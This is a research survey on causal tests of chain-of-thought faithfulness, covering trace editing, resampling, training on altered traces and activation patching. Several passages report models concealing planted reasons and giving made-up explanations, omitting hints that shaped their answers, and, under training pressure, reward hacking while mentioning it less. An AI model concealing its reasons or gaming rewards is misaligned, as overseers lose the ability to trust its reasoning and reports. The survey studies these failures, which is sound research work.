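The hint's total effect is 50 percentage points. The direct effect is 10, the effect through the trace is 35, and the other 5 appear only when the question and the trace change together. Separating these effects requires mixed cases, in which the question contains the hint but the trace was written without it, or the reverse. In medicine, nobody can observe such cases directly, because a patient can't take a drug and also have the blood pressure they would have had without it. With a language model, the researcher can paste one trace under the other question. The main difficulty is that a trace that discusses a hint looks odd under a question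 without one.

*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) reports that the degree to which a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace varies considerably between models and tasks. It also concludes that this dependence can't be determined from behaviour alone.

### Four possible structures

An early attempt to find out which routes models use came from Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models on six kinds of arithmetic and logic problems, which gave 24 combinations. First they kept the instruction fixed and replaced the trace with a corrupted one or, where they had one, a correct one. Then they kept the trace fixed and either reworded the instruction or added a misleading suggestion about the answer. They drew an arrow wherever accuracy changed significantly:

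| Structure | Does the trace affect the answer? | Does the instruction affect it directly? | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Yes | No | 4 |
| Common cause | No | Yes | 5 |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Isolation | No | No | 5 |

GPT-3.5 provides clear examples of the first two. On GSM8K, replacing the numbers in its traces with random ones reduced accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while the misleading suggestion made almost no difference. When the model added long numbers, corrupting the trace had little effect, but the suggestion reduced accuracy from 78.2% to 22.8% even though the trace stayed the same. Bao and colleagues describe the model in the second case as explaining an answer instead of reasoning towards it.

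The structures are less definite than the table suggests. The researchers never changed the question, which isn't part of the "instruction", so even in a chain the question may affect the answer directly. A missing arrow may also mean only that there were too few questions to detect an effect. When GPT-3.5 used its own traces, the misleading suggestion lowered its score on the logic set FOLIO by 2.5 points, which was not significant with 204 questions, while a loss of 1.7 points on ProofWriter was significant with 600. The researchers say that every combination is a mixture.

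### Restricting what the model can read

*CASE* (2026) tries to close the direct route from the question to the answer by preventing the model from attending to the question while it writes the answer. However, the model could still read the question when it computed the activations for the reasoning trace. As the paper acknowledges, those activations can contain information about the question that doesn't appear in the trace's text, and the model can still use that information when it writes the answer.

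*Causal Chain of Thought* (Gjoreski, 2026) introduces CausalCoT, a method that divides a problem into a graph of small questions and answers each one in a separate context containing only the steps it directly depends on. Suppose a train travels for three hours at 60 km/h and then another 40 km, and the question is how far it went in total. One step computes 180 km, and the next receives that result and adds 40. If someone changes 180 to 200, the final answer should become 240 km.

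The answers were on average 12 percentage points more sensitive to changes in intermediate steps than with the best alternative method, and up to 21 points more, while accuracy remained competitive. Much of this presumably follows from the design, because a step generated without access to the original problem has to depend largely on the steps before it. The result shows that a system can be built so that its written steps affect its answers, but not that steps affect answers as much in an ordinary trace. Even with this design, the model may not always reach its answer through the written steps. If it has already worked out the answer when it divides up the problem, the wording of a sub-question could reveal it.

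Editing the text cannot directly change computation that the model doesn't write out, and some newer methods, such as those in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), replace the written steps with internal ones.

### Planting a reason in the trace

The largest of the recent experiments inserted new ideas into traces. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three reasoning models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein for the scientists. The researchers then planted a sentence in the trace giving a reason to omit that item. The "extreme" reasons expressed hatred of humans, and the "plausible" ones were milder, for instance that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Each model answered each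 request 100 times per condition, which gave 15,000 ordinary runs and 30,000 with a planted reason.

Without a planted reason, all three models included the expected item more than 99% of the time. The table shows how often they still included it afterwards, and how often they cited the planted reason when the researchers asked why the item was missing:

| Model | Item included, extreme reason | Item included, plausible reason | Reason disclosed, extreme | Reason disclosed, plausible |
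|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The planted text affected the answers, since the requests were identical and the researchers decided which runs received it. But each planted sentence is in effect an instruction to leave something out. Following an instruction is different from depending on a step in a calculation, so these results don't show how much the models' usual reasoning affects their answers.

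The disclosure rates measure the honesty of the model's later explanation, which is different from the faithfulness of its trace. The trace contains the planted reason, but the later explanation omits it. The rates also appear to cover all 30,000 runs, including those in which the item was still on the list and there was no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 left the item out in 56.4% of the runs with a plausible reason, so its disclosure rate when it left the item out could be as high as 63%. The same correction gives at most 7% for extreme reasons, so the conclusion still holds for them.

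Hao and colleagues also report that activation patterns associated with deception and sycophancy were strong while the models made up other explanations. This is only a correlation, so the patterns may not contribute to the concealment.

### Cutting where the answer already seems settled

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines text edits with readings of the model's internal activations. After each step of a trace, the researchers used the model's own output matrix to convert these activations into a probability for the correct answer. They counted the model as committed to the correct answer if that probability exceeded 0.3, and compared this with whether the answer had appeared in the text yet. Across nine models and seven sets of questions, the two measures matched on 61.9% of steps.

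The most common kind of mismatch, accounting for 58.0% of about 168,000, was a step during which the internal reading hardly changed. The researchers call these "confabulated steps" and suggest that the model's answer is already fixed by then and the model is only continuing to write. To test this, they cut traces at a confabulated step and compared the result with cutting the same traces at a random step. Across 2,088 comparisons, accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher when they cut at the confabulated step.

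Cuts at flagged steps and random cuts can differ in ways that bias the comparison. If confabulated steps come after the model has found its answer, they tend to come late in the trace, while a random cut often falls before the model has done the important reasoning. Any late cut would then do better than a random one. A mismatch can also mean that the text already contains the answer while the internal reading is still low, and a cut at that point leaves the answer visible. A fairer control would be a cut at an unflagged step in the same position, in a trace that has revealed as much of the answer.

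A second test replaced the text of confabulated steps. This changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, which was not significant, while replacing matched neighbouring steps lowered accuracy more. Position is much less of a problem in this test, so it is better evidence that the answer depends little on the confabulated steps.

The study defines five types of mismatch, but they overlap heavily. "Premature convergence" means that the internal reading settles on the answer at least two steps before it appears in the text, and "contradictory states" means that the reading and the text disagree with high confidence. Both definitions fit a case where the reading settles early with high confidence and the answer is written late, and the correlation between the two types was 0.937. In one large sample, 68.4% of the unfaithful steps met more than one definition. Li and colleagues therefore treat the types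 as descriptions, not as separate causal mechanisms. To argue that each type has a different internal cause, a researcher would first have to find cases where only one type occurs.

### Text that the model would not have written

A model would almost never write that it must avoid Einstein because it hates humans, so planting that sentence has a real effect, but not one that occurs in the model's normal reasoning. The effect may also come from how the sentence differs in style from the text around it, rather than from its content. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* found that reasoning models are sensitive to changes of style. One control is to insert a sentence in the same unfamiliar style that repeats what the trace already contains. An odd sentence may even make the model reach its answer in a different way, in which case the experiment measures a process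 that the edit created.

Resampling avoids most of these problems by having the model write the alternatives. The researcher cuts the trace at some point, has the model continue it many times, and groups the continuations by what their first sentence does. Suppose the first sentence proposes checking the result in 80 of 200 continuations, and 60 of those 80 (75%) end in a correct answer, compared with 66 of the other 120 (55%). The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 33.

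This looks like a mere correlation, but in this case it also gives the causal effect:

p(correct | earlier text, sentence) = p(correct | earlier text, do(sentence))

All 200 continuations start from the same question and earlier text, so they share any early commitment to an answer. Only the random choice of tokens determines which sentence comes next, much as a coin toss assigns patients to a treatment. Difficulty and early luck therefore can't explain the difference, though they could when researchers compared whole traces. The equation holds only if the researcher keeps every continuation, whatever its answer, and groups them by the next sentence alone.

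Resampling has its own limits. If the model proposes a check in only 1% of continuations, getting 100 examples takes about 10,000 runs. If it always proposes one, the researcher has no runs without a check for comparison and has to go back to editing. The model may also skip the check at first but propose it two sentences later, which makes the check seem less important than it is. Finally, resampling measures the effect of the whole sentence, including its tone and length, so the researcher needs further variants to separate these from its content.

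### Whether the trace reports what influenced the answer

In April 2025, Anthropic published a study of whether models mention hints they have used. The researchers put hints into multiple-choice questions, for example that a Stanford professor had indicated option A. When a hint influenced the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions. But the questions were easy enough to answer without a chain of thought, and Anthropic notes that it may be harder for a model to leave out its real reasons when a task requires one.

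Young (2026) studied 10,276 traces from 12 open-weight models in which a hint had influenced the answer, and used three methods to detect whether each trace mentioned the hint. One method searched for fixed patterns, another added a language model to that search, and the third used Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge. Young concludes that faithfulness, measured in this way, is not an objective property of a model. Percentages from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies count mentions in the same way.

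Researchers also disagree about what an omission means. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, by Zaman and Srivastava, argues that a trace that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because no short text can describe everything a network computes. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. In one of those tests, they replace the trace with three dots and count it as faithful if the answer changes. A changed answer shows that the trace influenced the answer, but a trace can do that and still leave out the hint. An unmentioned hint is still a serious gap for someone who reads traces to find out why a model gave an answer.

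A hint that a model doesn't mention may have much of its effect on the answer through the trace. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that traces with omissions often help produce the answer rather than only justify it afterwards. On this account, a hint that points to option C makes the model slightly more likely to write sentences that favour C, and those sentences then lead it to choose C. The model doesn't mention the hint because doing so wouldn't help with the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, takes a compatible view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, which says that a chain of thought is better understood as a scratchpad than as a report.

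A researcher could test the proposal with the table of hints and traces above. They would collect traces that the model wrote after seeing the hint but that don't mention it, and paste them under the same question without the hint. If the model then chose C more often than it does with its ordinary traces, the hint would have affected the answer through text that never mentions it.

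## Training on altered reasoning to separate structure from content

Edits to a finished trace test a model that has already learned to write and use such traces. Researchers can also intervene earlier, by altering the traces a model learns from. They take one set of worked solutions, make several versions of it, say one with the steps in random order and one with random digits, and train a copy of the same model on each. All the copies then answer the same new questions. The experiment compares

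p(correct | do(training traces = original))

p(correct | do(training traces = shuffled))

The researcher decides which copy of the model learns which structure, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain a gap between the copies, as it could when researchers only observed template adherence. But it is hard to change the structure of a trace without also changing its content, and any change in content could also explain the gap.

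### Shuffled steps and random digits

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) started with 4,618 long mathematics traces written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They used these traces to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-weight model that didn't normally reason at such length.

To change the content, they replaced digits with random ones, removed sentences containing words such as "wait", or used traces that had reached a wrong answer. To change the structure, they had another model split each trace into steps wherever it backtracked, checked something or changed direction. They then deleted steps, shuffled them, or replaced them with steps from other traces. The written-up solution after the reasoning stayed intact. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems:

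| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Unaltered | 66.3% |
| Ending in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| All "wait"-type sentences removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

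Li and colleagues conclude that structure is critical and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. The best evidence that structure matters comes from the shuffled version, which contains the same text in a different order. Shuffling all the steps eliminated the benefit of training. The model still wrote long traces, but over 92% of its responses opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was not yet anything to reconsider.

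The second part is hard to reconcile with the 2.7%. The collapse was probably sudden because partial corruption leaves the right digit as the best guess. If 70% of digits are replaced at random, the original digit still appears 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus a tenth of the other 70%), and each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A model trained to predict the next token can therefore still learn to prefer the right digit. Once every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the training text contains no arithmetic. So the model tolerated a lot of random noise in the numbers but still needed them.

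There is also no common scale for the two kinds of damage. Randomising 70% of the digits lowered accuracy by 4.3 points and shuffling a third of the steps lowered it by 4.0, but there is no reason to treat these changes as equally severe. Differences of this size may also be partly chance. Removing 20% of the "wait"-type sentences led to lower accuracy (62.3%) than removing 50% (65.9%), which is hard to explain as a real effect. The loss from shuffling every step is larger and appears on all four sets of problems.

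The traces with wrong answers need separate treatment because they are apparently a different collection, not altered copies of the originals. They may come from harder problems. A trace can also contain many correct steps before going wrong near the end, so a model can learn a good deal of correct mathematics from it.

### Traces that belong to another problem

Ordinary written reasoning is difficult to check by program, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used iGSM, a synthetic set of school-level problems. One problem gives facts about manatees in a salt marsh and the organs of each manatee, then asks how many organs the marsh contains. Whole numbers wrap round at 23, so 21 + 18 = 16. The program that generates a problem also records which quantities each step requires. The program counts a trace as valid if the trace can be parsed, refers only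 to quantities it has already defined, uses the right inputs at each step, gets the arithmetic right and ends with the quantity in the question.

Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch, each with 124 million weights, on problems that needed up to 15 operations. The models differed only in the traces that came with the problems. In the "swapped" version, every problem came with the trace of an unrelated one. In the "scrambled" versions, the opening sentences of each trace became a jumble of the same tokens, and the rest stayed intact. The researchers tested every model on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty:

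| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 15.0% |
| All scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |

The swapped model answered 82% of the familiar type of problem correctly without ever writing a valid trace. The model with no trace did better, at 87.6%, so the swapped model's score is not evidence that a trace helps whatever it contains. Both scores are high because nearly half of these problems needed four operations or fewer, and both models almost always solved those. On problems with exactly 15 operations, the swapped model scored 19.9%, not far above the roughly 15% that a model would score by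 always answering zero.

The scrambled versions are better evidence that an invalid trace can be useful. With the first 30% of sentences scrambled, none of the model's traces passed the check, yet it solved three quarters of the 15-operation problems, compared with a quarter for the model that wrote no trace. But a single error fails the whole trace, and most of each trace was still readable. The model may have worked out the first few values internally and then relied on the intact steps. With 10% scrambled, accuracy was about the same as with valid traces. The two-point lead at 23 operations means little, since two runs of the ordinary training differed by about ten points there.

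### Correct answers with invalid steps

The model that learned only from valid traces sometimes gave correct answers with invalid traces. This was true of 0.5% of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) at 23. About half of those 750 traces looked fine on their own and failed only when the program compared them with the problem.

Many of the errors did not affect the final answer. In 377 of the 750 traces, the main fault was a step that used the wrong input. In 234 of these, the mistake left the value unchanged, and in another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. One trace added 7 to the number of an owl's cells instead of the number of its organs, but both numbers were zero. A model that relied entirely on that trace would still have answered correctly. The 31.6% is therefore not the share of answers that the model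 reached through reasoning missing from the trace.

Validity also remained a good predictor of correctness. The published counts for 23 operations imply that 94% of valid traces came with a correct answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones.

Puduppully and colleagues say they do not conclude that "chain-of-thought does not matter". They note that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model, and that they did not measure faithfulness. They claim that a correct answer, a valid trace and other signs of good reasoning don't always occur together, especially on problems harder than those in training. Because their models are small and their problems synthetic, they don't extend the figures to the most capable models.

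### Short solutions as a sign of planning

The same study also tested a claim about mechanism that had been inferred from the structure of traces. The paper that introduced iGSM reported that its models wrote the shortest possible solutions, and took this as evidence that the models plan which quantities they need. But the training traces were always the shortest possible too, so the models could have learned this from them.

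Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, whether or not the question required it. On 15-operation problems, only 40% of its traces were free of unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary model. Short solutions therefore depend at least partly on the training text.

They also changed which quantity a problem asked for, leaving the rest of its text the same. In training, the question had always asked for the last quantity in the chain of calculations. When it asked for a different one, the ordinary model sometimes kept calculating towards the old endpoint. Among correct answers to problems generated with 20 operations, the share with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant facts. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities were on the path to the old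 endpoint.

These results show that the model partly follows a habit of computing towards the end of the chain. They don't rule out planning, because even in the version with more irrelevant facts, about 90% of the correct answers had no unnecessary steps. A model that always computed towards the end of the chain would have done much worse.

### Priming a model with habits

Structure can also mean the kinds of move a model makes. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, began with a correlation between such moves and improvement, then tested it. They trained two models with 3 billion weights on Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using the same reinforcement learning for both. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models scored low at first,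 but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30%.

From the start, Qwen also checked results, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often. This difference alone is weak evidence that these habits matter, because two models from different companies differ in many other ways.

The researchers therefore gave Llama the habits before reinforcement learning by training it briefly on Countdown traces that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display particular habits. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen, and it did just as well when the traces displayed the habits but ended in wrong answers. Llama scored about 30 to 35% with two controls, one with empty reasoning and one with placeholder tokens of the same length as the real traces. Gandhi and colleagues call the habits a causal factor in self-improvement.

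The experiment shows that training on these traces made the later improvement possible. It is less clear that the habits caused the improvement, because the placeholder traces lack arithmetic and attempted solutions as well as habits. A stricter control would contain the same number of real attempts but no checking or backtracking. All five sets of traces with the habits included backtracking, so the comparison can't show whether checking alone would have been enough.

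A second experiment comes closer to that control. From a collection of mathematical web pages, the researchers made two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one with many examples of the four habits and one with few. The same model rewrote both sets in the same format. Llama caught up with Qwen after training on the first set but improved little after training on the second. But pages in the first set may still cover different topics or contain fuller solutions. Writing two versions of each page, one with the habits and one without, would remove these differences.

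Reinforcement learning also changed the habits. After Llama had learned all four, it checked and backtracked more, but set fewer subgoals and worked backwards less. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the right one. A score based on wording would have shown less checking, even though Qwen was still testing its attempts.

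### Why the results seem to conflict

Li and colleagues found that models can learn from traces in which most of the numbers are wrong, and Gandhi and colleagues found the same for traces with wrong answers. Yet the model learned nothing useful about long problems from the swapped iGSM traces, each of which was a perfectly formed solution to a different problem. If structure matters most, these traces should have worked well, because they would score as high as valid traces on template adherence.

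Much of the conflict comes from the word "structure". In the study by Li and colleagues, the closest match to a swapped trace is the version whose steps all came from other traces. It led to the lowest accuracy of any structural change. They classify it as structural damage because the steps no longer follow from one another, but the steps also concern the wrong problem, which is just as much a change of content. Both experiments indicate that a trace with no connection to its question is poor training material, and they differ mainly in how the damage is classified.

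What the model already knows probably matters too. Qwen2.5-32B could do arithmetic and solve more than half of the test problems before Li and colleagues trained it, so it mainly had to learn from the new traces how to reason at greater length. In the Countdown experiment, reinforcement learning after the priming rewarded correct answers and could correct errors learned during priming. The small iGSM models started from random weights and had only the training problems to learn from. Wrong content should do the least harm when a model has another source of correct content. None of the three studies tests this explanation directly. One test would be to make two versions of the iGSM traces, one with random digits but the steps in order and one with the original digits but the steps shuffled, and train both a new model and a pretrained one on each version.

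The task also matters. Puduppully and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study of maze solving, where models trained on unrelated traces did well on new types of maze, sometimes better than all the other models. They suggest the results differ because the new mazes only rearranged a grid of the same size, whereas harder iGSM problems need more sequential steps. A model can do only a limited number of steps internally before it has to write something down.

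### Training pressure on the written reasoning

Training can also change how well the text of a trace predicts behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google examined the effect on reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

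A hypothetical example shows how this affects someone who relies on the text. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 solutions use a shortcut at first, and that traces of solutions without a shortcut never mention one. Of the 911 traces that mention no shortcut, 11 (1.2%) come from solutions that used one. With 26% more shortcuts and the later rate of omission, this rises to 46 of 920 (5%), about four times the original share.

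In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. The pressure therefore probably caused the decline in mentions, although the comparison involves only two runs. Shortcuts became more common as mentions of them declined, so the model evidently didn't need to write about a shortcut to take one. It is unclear from the figures whether the model learned to conceal the shortcuts or only to avoid certain words.

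### What training leaves open about the trained model

All of these experiments produce models with different weights. Comparing a model that learned from ordered steps with one that learned from shuffled steps measures the effect of the training data, but it doesn't identify what the first model does when it answers a question. Ordered traces might raise accuracy by teaching a model to use the result of each step in the next, or by teaching it to explore more approaches before it settles on an answer.

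On iGSM, for example, the model without a trace solved every test problem with up to four operations, so a network of that size can learn to solve them internally. The model that learned from valid traces also solved them all, but it may have calculated the answers internally or read the values from its trace. To find out which, a researcher would have to change a value in that model's trace and see whether the answer changes to match.

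## When an intervention changes the mechanism it measures

Changing a value in a trace shows how a model uses that value only if the model handles the altered trace the same way as the original. The same condition applies to changes in activations. This condition often fails because the rest of the network can respond to the change. An experiment can then measure a real effect and still give the wrong idea of what the model does without the intervention.

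### Copying an activation between two runs

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates activation patching with a model that can complete sentences about where famous landmarks are. The researcher saves the output of one component, such as an attention head, while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", then substitutes it for the same component's output while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component seems to matter for recalling the location.

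To compare components, researchers often put the effect on a scale from 0 to 1. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes it as

recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted)

Here g is a score, such as how strongly the model favours "Paris" over "Rome". The clean run supplies the activation, and the corrupted run receives it. If g is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch, the recovery is 6/8, or 0.75.

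### Enough, but perhaps not necessary

High recovery means that supplying this activation is enough to restore most of the behaviour, given everything else in the run. It doesn't show that the model needs the component. Suppose that two heads carry the location in the clean run, and that the corrupted prompt names no landmark at all:

| Experiment | If either head is enough | If the model needs both heads |
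|---|---|---|
| Copy one head's activation into the corrupted run | The model answers "Paris" | Nothing changes |
| Disable one head in the clean run | Nothing changes | The model no longer answers "Paris" |

A researcher who only copies activations will find each head sufficient in the first case and may overlook both in the second. One who only disables heads may overlook both in the first case but will find each necessary in the second.

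High recovery can reveal little about which parts of a model belong to a mechanism, as results from GPT-2 Small show. Asiaee tested sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Copying the activations of 13 heads recovered 97% of the clean behaviour on average, and copying just three recovered 96%. Those three are "name movers", late heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. This doesn't show that the earlier heads are unnecessary, because the copied activations come from a clean run and already contain the results of whatever the earlier heads did there.

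### Altering a sum in GPT-OSS-20B

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) at Brown University examined what happens when the model can react to an intervention in *Schrödinger's CoT*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add pairs of three-digit numbers, a task easy enough that the model might solve it with or without the written steps. They produced 256 traces in a fixed format, so that only the numbers differed. For 111 + 435, the trace splits 435 into 400, 30 and 5, then lists 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541 and 541 + 5 = 546. It gives the total twice before the final answer.

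Kang and colleagues changed one number in the trace and checked whether the next result changed to match. For example, if the second 511 becomes 611, the next result should be 641. The model wrote the matching result 39.3% of the time, averaged over five steps. At one step it only had to copy the total, and it still gave the original total about half the time. The researchers conclude that in those cases the model had reached its answer independently of the trace.

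However, most numbers appear in the trace more than once. For the step that adds 30 to 511, the researchers also changed the other copy:

| Number changed | Next result changes to match |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

The end of the trace behaved the same way. Changing only the last statement of the total never changed the final answer, while changing the last two changed it 99.2% of the time. Single edits therefore greatly understate how much the model can depend on its trace. When the two copies disagree, the model usually gives the result that follows from the original question. Kang and colleagues call this a clear case of justification, meaning that the written step supports a result the model reached in another way. But going back to the question is also a sensible response to a contradiction, and this result doesn't show that the model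 does so when the copies agree.

In another experiment, the model continued freely after the error. Two people labelled 60 of the continuations. In 73% of them the model openly corrected the mistake, and in 3% it carried the mistake through to a wrong answer. In 10% it added a step that led back to the right answer, such as subtracting 325 for no other reason, and in 13% it left the error in its working but gave the right total. These percentages are rough, because the 60 continuations came from only five addition problems. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all 3,072 continuations, the figures were 67%, 12%, 16% and 6%, in the same order. Open correction is also hard to interpret, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. The model may have checked the step, or it may have already computed the right total and corrected the step because it didn't lead there.

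### Layers and attention

To see where the reaction begins, the researchers again used the step that adds 30 and replaced the altered number's activation at one layer at a time. They took the replacement from a run on a different problem, in which the new number was correct. The model usually gave the result that matched the new number when they patched a layer between 5 and 19, and mostly gave the original result when they patched an earlier or later layer.

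Kang and colleagues infer that early layers compare the number with its context and mark it as doubtful, so a replacement made after this check is not marked. A replacement made very late comes after the model has computed a result. When they replaced the activations in every layer up to a given point, the pattern was similar, which suggests that the mark is in the activations of the altered number itself.

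Another possible explanation is that the patch inserts more information than an edit to the text does. In the run that supplied the activation, the question and the earlier steps all supported the new number, and attention may have added some of that support to the activation by layer 5. A useful control would be to patch in an activation from a neutral sentence containing the number, which would carry neither doubt nor support.

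The researchers then froze the attention patterns, which determine how much each head copies from each earlier token. They took the patterns from 20 other addition problems and imposed them while the model processed the altered trace:

| Attention | Next result changes to match |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Frozen to patterns from undisturbed runs | 73.3% |
| Frozen to patterns from other disturbed runs | 14.7% |

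The third row is the control. Both frozen conditions force the model to use attention from a different problem, so freezing in general can't explain the gap of almost 59 points between them. Kang and colleagues conclude that the edit shifts the model's attention, and that the step depends less on the altered number than it would in an ordinary run.

They also tried subtracting a "doubt" vector, a direction that earlier research had linked to backtracking. This raised the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%, while subtracting random vectors of similar size had little effect. But the average difference between disturbed and undisturbed activations barely resembled the doubt vector, and the researchers consider the result inconclusive.

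### Is frozen attention natural?

A model normally computes its attention pattern from the text it is processing. This experiment applies the attention pattern from an error-free problem to a text that contains an error, a combination that never occurs in ordinary use. The control rules out damage that any frozen pattern would cause, but not damage that depends on the particular pattern.

Results at other steps are a reason for caution. At the first addition, attention patterns from disturbed runs often made the model produce seemingly random numbers. At the first statement of the total, the model produced fewer matching results with either kind of frozen attention than with free attention. Kang and colleagues suspect that freezing attention damages the model's mechanisms in general, because each head then copies from positions that don't suit the current content. So the 73.3% figure is good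 evidence that attention shifts after an edit, but it isn't an estimate of how often the model uses the number in ordinary runs.

Changing both copies of 511 requires no freezing and supports the same conclusion. When the two copies agreed, the model followed them every time, even though the question and the addition just before them (111 + 400) implied a different number. In an ordinary run, though, the question and the trace imply the same result, so both could contribute to it, and the experiment can't show how much each does.

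### Components that take over

Networks can also compensate when a researcher disables one of their parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the original top answer. In one example, disabling layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more.

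This creates a gap between two measures of importance:

total effect = Y(do(Z = z′)) − Y(do(Z = z))

direct effect = Y(do(Z = z′, M = m)) − Y(do(Z = z))

Suppose a layer adds 10 points to the score of the right answer, and other layers supply 7 points when it fails. The direct effect of replacing the layer's activation, with all other activations held at their values from the undisturbed run, is −10. An ordinary ablation lets the other layers compensate, so it measures the total effect, which is −3.

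These numbers are close to the real ones. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Part of this recovery came from other attention layers, and the rest came from late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the top answer and now lowered it less. Some researchers had suspected that networks learn such backups from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but DeepMind trained this model without it.

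Layers also counteract each other when nobody intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven open model families, many layers partly reverse what the layer before them has just added. The reversal is selective. If a small change Δ reaches the next layer along certain directions, what remains afterwards is roughly

Δ + λΔ

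For the strongest directions in the earlier layer's output, λ was often close to −1, which cancels the change, or around 0.5, which enlarges it by half. A patch may therefore have little effect because the next layer cancels it, even if the model uses the information. When Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's contribution entirely, the next layer sometimes added in the same direction. They warn that such extreme changes put the model in states that don't arise in normal use.

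Measuring direct and total effects together reveals compensation, and so does disabling a component along with its likely backups. But measuring the direct effect requires holding every other activation at its old value after one has changed, which puts the network in another state it would not reach on its own.

### Pathways that only a patch activates

Compensation can hide a component's importance. Patching can also do the opposite and make an unused part of the network look important. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network of three hidden units:

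h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals the input, and all of the signal passes through h₃. The first unit contains the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is always zero, although a nonzero value there could affect the output.

Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole component. Suppose they patch along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This doesn't prove that the direction carries the input, because the patch moved part of the difference in h₁ between the two runs into h₂, which the network never uses in unpatched runs.

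The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small, with the sentences about Mary and John. Makelov and colleagues used an optimisation method to find a direction in one feed-forward layer that would make the model favour the wrong name. Patching this direction reduced the preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the whole layer slightly increased that preference, which would be unexpected if the layer carried the information. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed a similar test, with a reduction of 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model favours the wrong name.

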